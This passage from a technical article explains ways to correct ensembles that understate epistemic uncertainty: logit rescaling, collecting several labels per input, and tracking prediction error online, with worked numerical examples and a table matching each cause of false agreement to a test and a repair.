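### Rescale both kinds of uncertainty

If members disagree on the right inputs but by the wrong amount, rescaling may be enough. *JUCAL* replaces each member's logits f_m with

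[(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ f_m] / c₁,

where f̄ is the average of the members' logits. The constant c₁ is a temperature shared by all members, and c₂ moves their logits away from the average or towards it. The method chooses the pair of constants that gives the pooled prediction the lowest log loss on validation data.

With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, members' predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012, and their disagreement rises from 0.368 to 0.627 nats. If both members predict 0.5, their predictions don't change whatever the constants, so rescaling can't create disagreement between members that agree completely.

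In tests on six text-classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set, the method lowered log loss by up to 15 per cent compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most datasets, five rescaled models did better than 50 models with ordinary temperature scaling. The calculation took a few minutes on a CPU, whereas fine-tuning the models had taken 3,800 hours on GPUs.

The improved log loss is good evidence for the pooled prediction but weaker evidence for the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have the same pooled prediction as two that both predict 0.5, so the log loss is the same whichever label occurs. Validation data can therefore provide evidence for the right split only indirectly, through the split's effect on pooled predictions for other inputs.

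### Collect several labels for each input

A second label can distinguish ignorance from noise. If two doctors independently judge each X-ray, their answers will match on about half of the truly ambiguous scans, but on all of the clear ones. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict such pairs of labels. They then measure how much seeing one label changes its prediction of the other:

V(y | x) = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)],

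where p(y | y, x) is the predicted probability that the second label is y when the first one is. For a coin known to be fair, the first toss doesn't change the prediction, so V is zero. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, seeing heads once raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.82, so V is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. This is the squared error of predicting 0.5 when the truth is 0.9 or 0.1. They prove that, if the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the squared error of its probabilities on average.

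The best version predicted the error well on the same CIFAR-10 images. On the original task, its average estimate was 0.054 and the actual squared error was 0.052. On the harder task, the estimate was 0.153 and the actual error was 0.150. Its accuracy on the original task was 94.9 per cent, the same as the ensemble's.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels. They call a model higher-order calibrated if it predicts a mixture of label distributions that matches the true mixture among inputs that receive the same prediction. An ensemble predicts such a mixture, with one distribution from each member. If the ensemble is higher-order calibrated, its disagreement equals the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities of those inputs to their mean, and the mean entropy of its members equals the true average noise. This holds for any model class.

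Two labels per input determine the variance but not the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For example, one coin's probability of heads may be 0.9 or 0.1, with equal weights, and another's may be 0, 0.5 or 1, with weights of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. Two flips match equally often for both coins, but the divergence is 0.368 nats for the first and 0.444 for the second. More labels per input narrow the range of possible divergences, but the number of examples needed grows as K^k for K classes and k labels per input. With ten classes, K^k is 100 for two labels and 100,000 for five.

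The main drawback is having to collect the labels, and outcomes that occur only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers, can't be given a second label. The labels must also be independent. If a second doctor sees the first one's answer, the labels will match too often, and the method will misclassify ambiguity as ignorance.

### Track the error after each step

When outcomes arrive soon after predictions, the system can check its predictions as it runs. If the pooled predictions are calibrated, their average log loss should be close to their average entropy. Suppose an ensemble keeps giving the more likely outcome a probability of 0.9. If it is calibrated, its expected loss is 0.325 nats per step. If the outcomes become coin tosses, the expected loss rises to 1.204 nats. Over ten steps, the average would normally vary by about 0.21 nats by chance, so the change is usually clear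 even if the members still agree. On the slippery floor, for example, the robot's prediction error nearly tripled while disagreement fell.

The same outcomes can train an error predictor. Lahlou and colleagues record the loss on each new example before adding it to the training data, so they need no separate held-out set. When they searched for the highest point of an unknown function with many local peaks, the error predictor led to the highest peak, while a search guided by ensemble disagreement easily got stuck. They repeated this comparison only five times, each from six starting points.

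Tracking requires little computation, but it gives a warning only after some errors have occurred, so it isn't enough when a single mistake would be unacceptable. It also misses calibrated hedged predictions, because their average loss matches their entropy.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause of false agreement | Sign | Test that exposes it | Repair that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
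| No member can represent the pattern | Excess loss remains however much data the members get | Compare held-out loss with a richer model's | A richer model class, or several labels per input |
| Training biases all members in the same direction | Members predict noise where repeated labels agree | Compare disagreement with error, region by region | Error predictor with an independent noise estimate |
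| Members extend the same trend | Entropy and disagreement both fall far from the data | Withhold a range of inputs | Feature density |
| Members ignore part of the input | Changing that part doesn't change their predictions | Compare disagreement with error where that part matters | Error tracking, or training data in which that part matters |
| Members share pretraining or most of their layers | They give the same wrong answers | Compare disagreement with error | Separately trained members, or an error predictor |
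| Initial weights are too small | Disagreement depends on their scale, but loss doesn't | Retrain with larger initial weights | Rescaling |
| Wide members average internally | Disagreement falls much more than loss as width grows | Retrain with wider members | Rescaling if some disagreement remains, or possibly masking parts of each network |
| Members learn the same hedged prediction from many tasks | High member entropy but almost no disagreement | Compare disagreement with the exact mutual information | Several labels that share the same hidden cause |

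The last row applies to the hidden-bit problem, in which the label in region B is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. After long training, the members' disagreement was 0.00035 nats, compared with a mutual information of 0.368 nats.

Several of the repairs fail here. Feature density does not flag these problems as unusual, because the networks have trained on many like them. Rescaling would have to multiply the differences between the members' logits by about 42 to turn typical predictions of 0.513 and 0.487 into 0.9 and 0.1. That would not lower the validation loss, because 0.5 is already the best pooled prediction.

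Two labels from region B in each problem do reveal the missing knowledge. The two labels match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so about 820 of 1,000 pairs should match, compared with about 500 if the labels were fair coin tosses. When the average probability is 0.5, the matching rate equals 0.5 plus twice the variance of the true probability, so a rate of 0.82 gives a variance of 0.16. Mutual information is at least twice this variance, or 0.32 nats, close to the exact value of 0.368.

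The pairs show how much epistemic uncertainty the networks have, but finding the value of the bit in a new problem still requires labels from region B of that problem.
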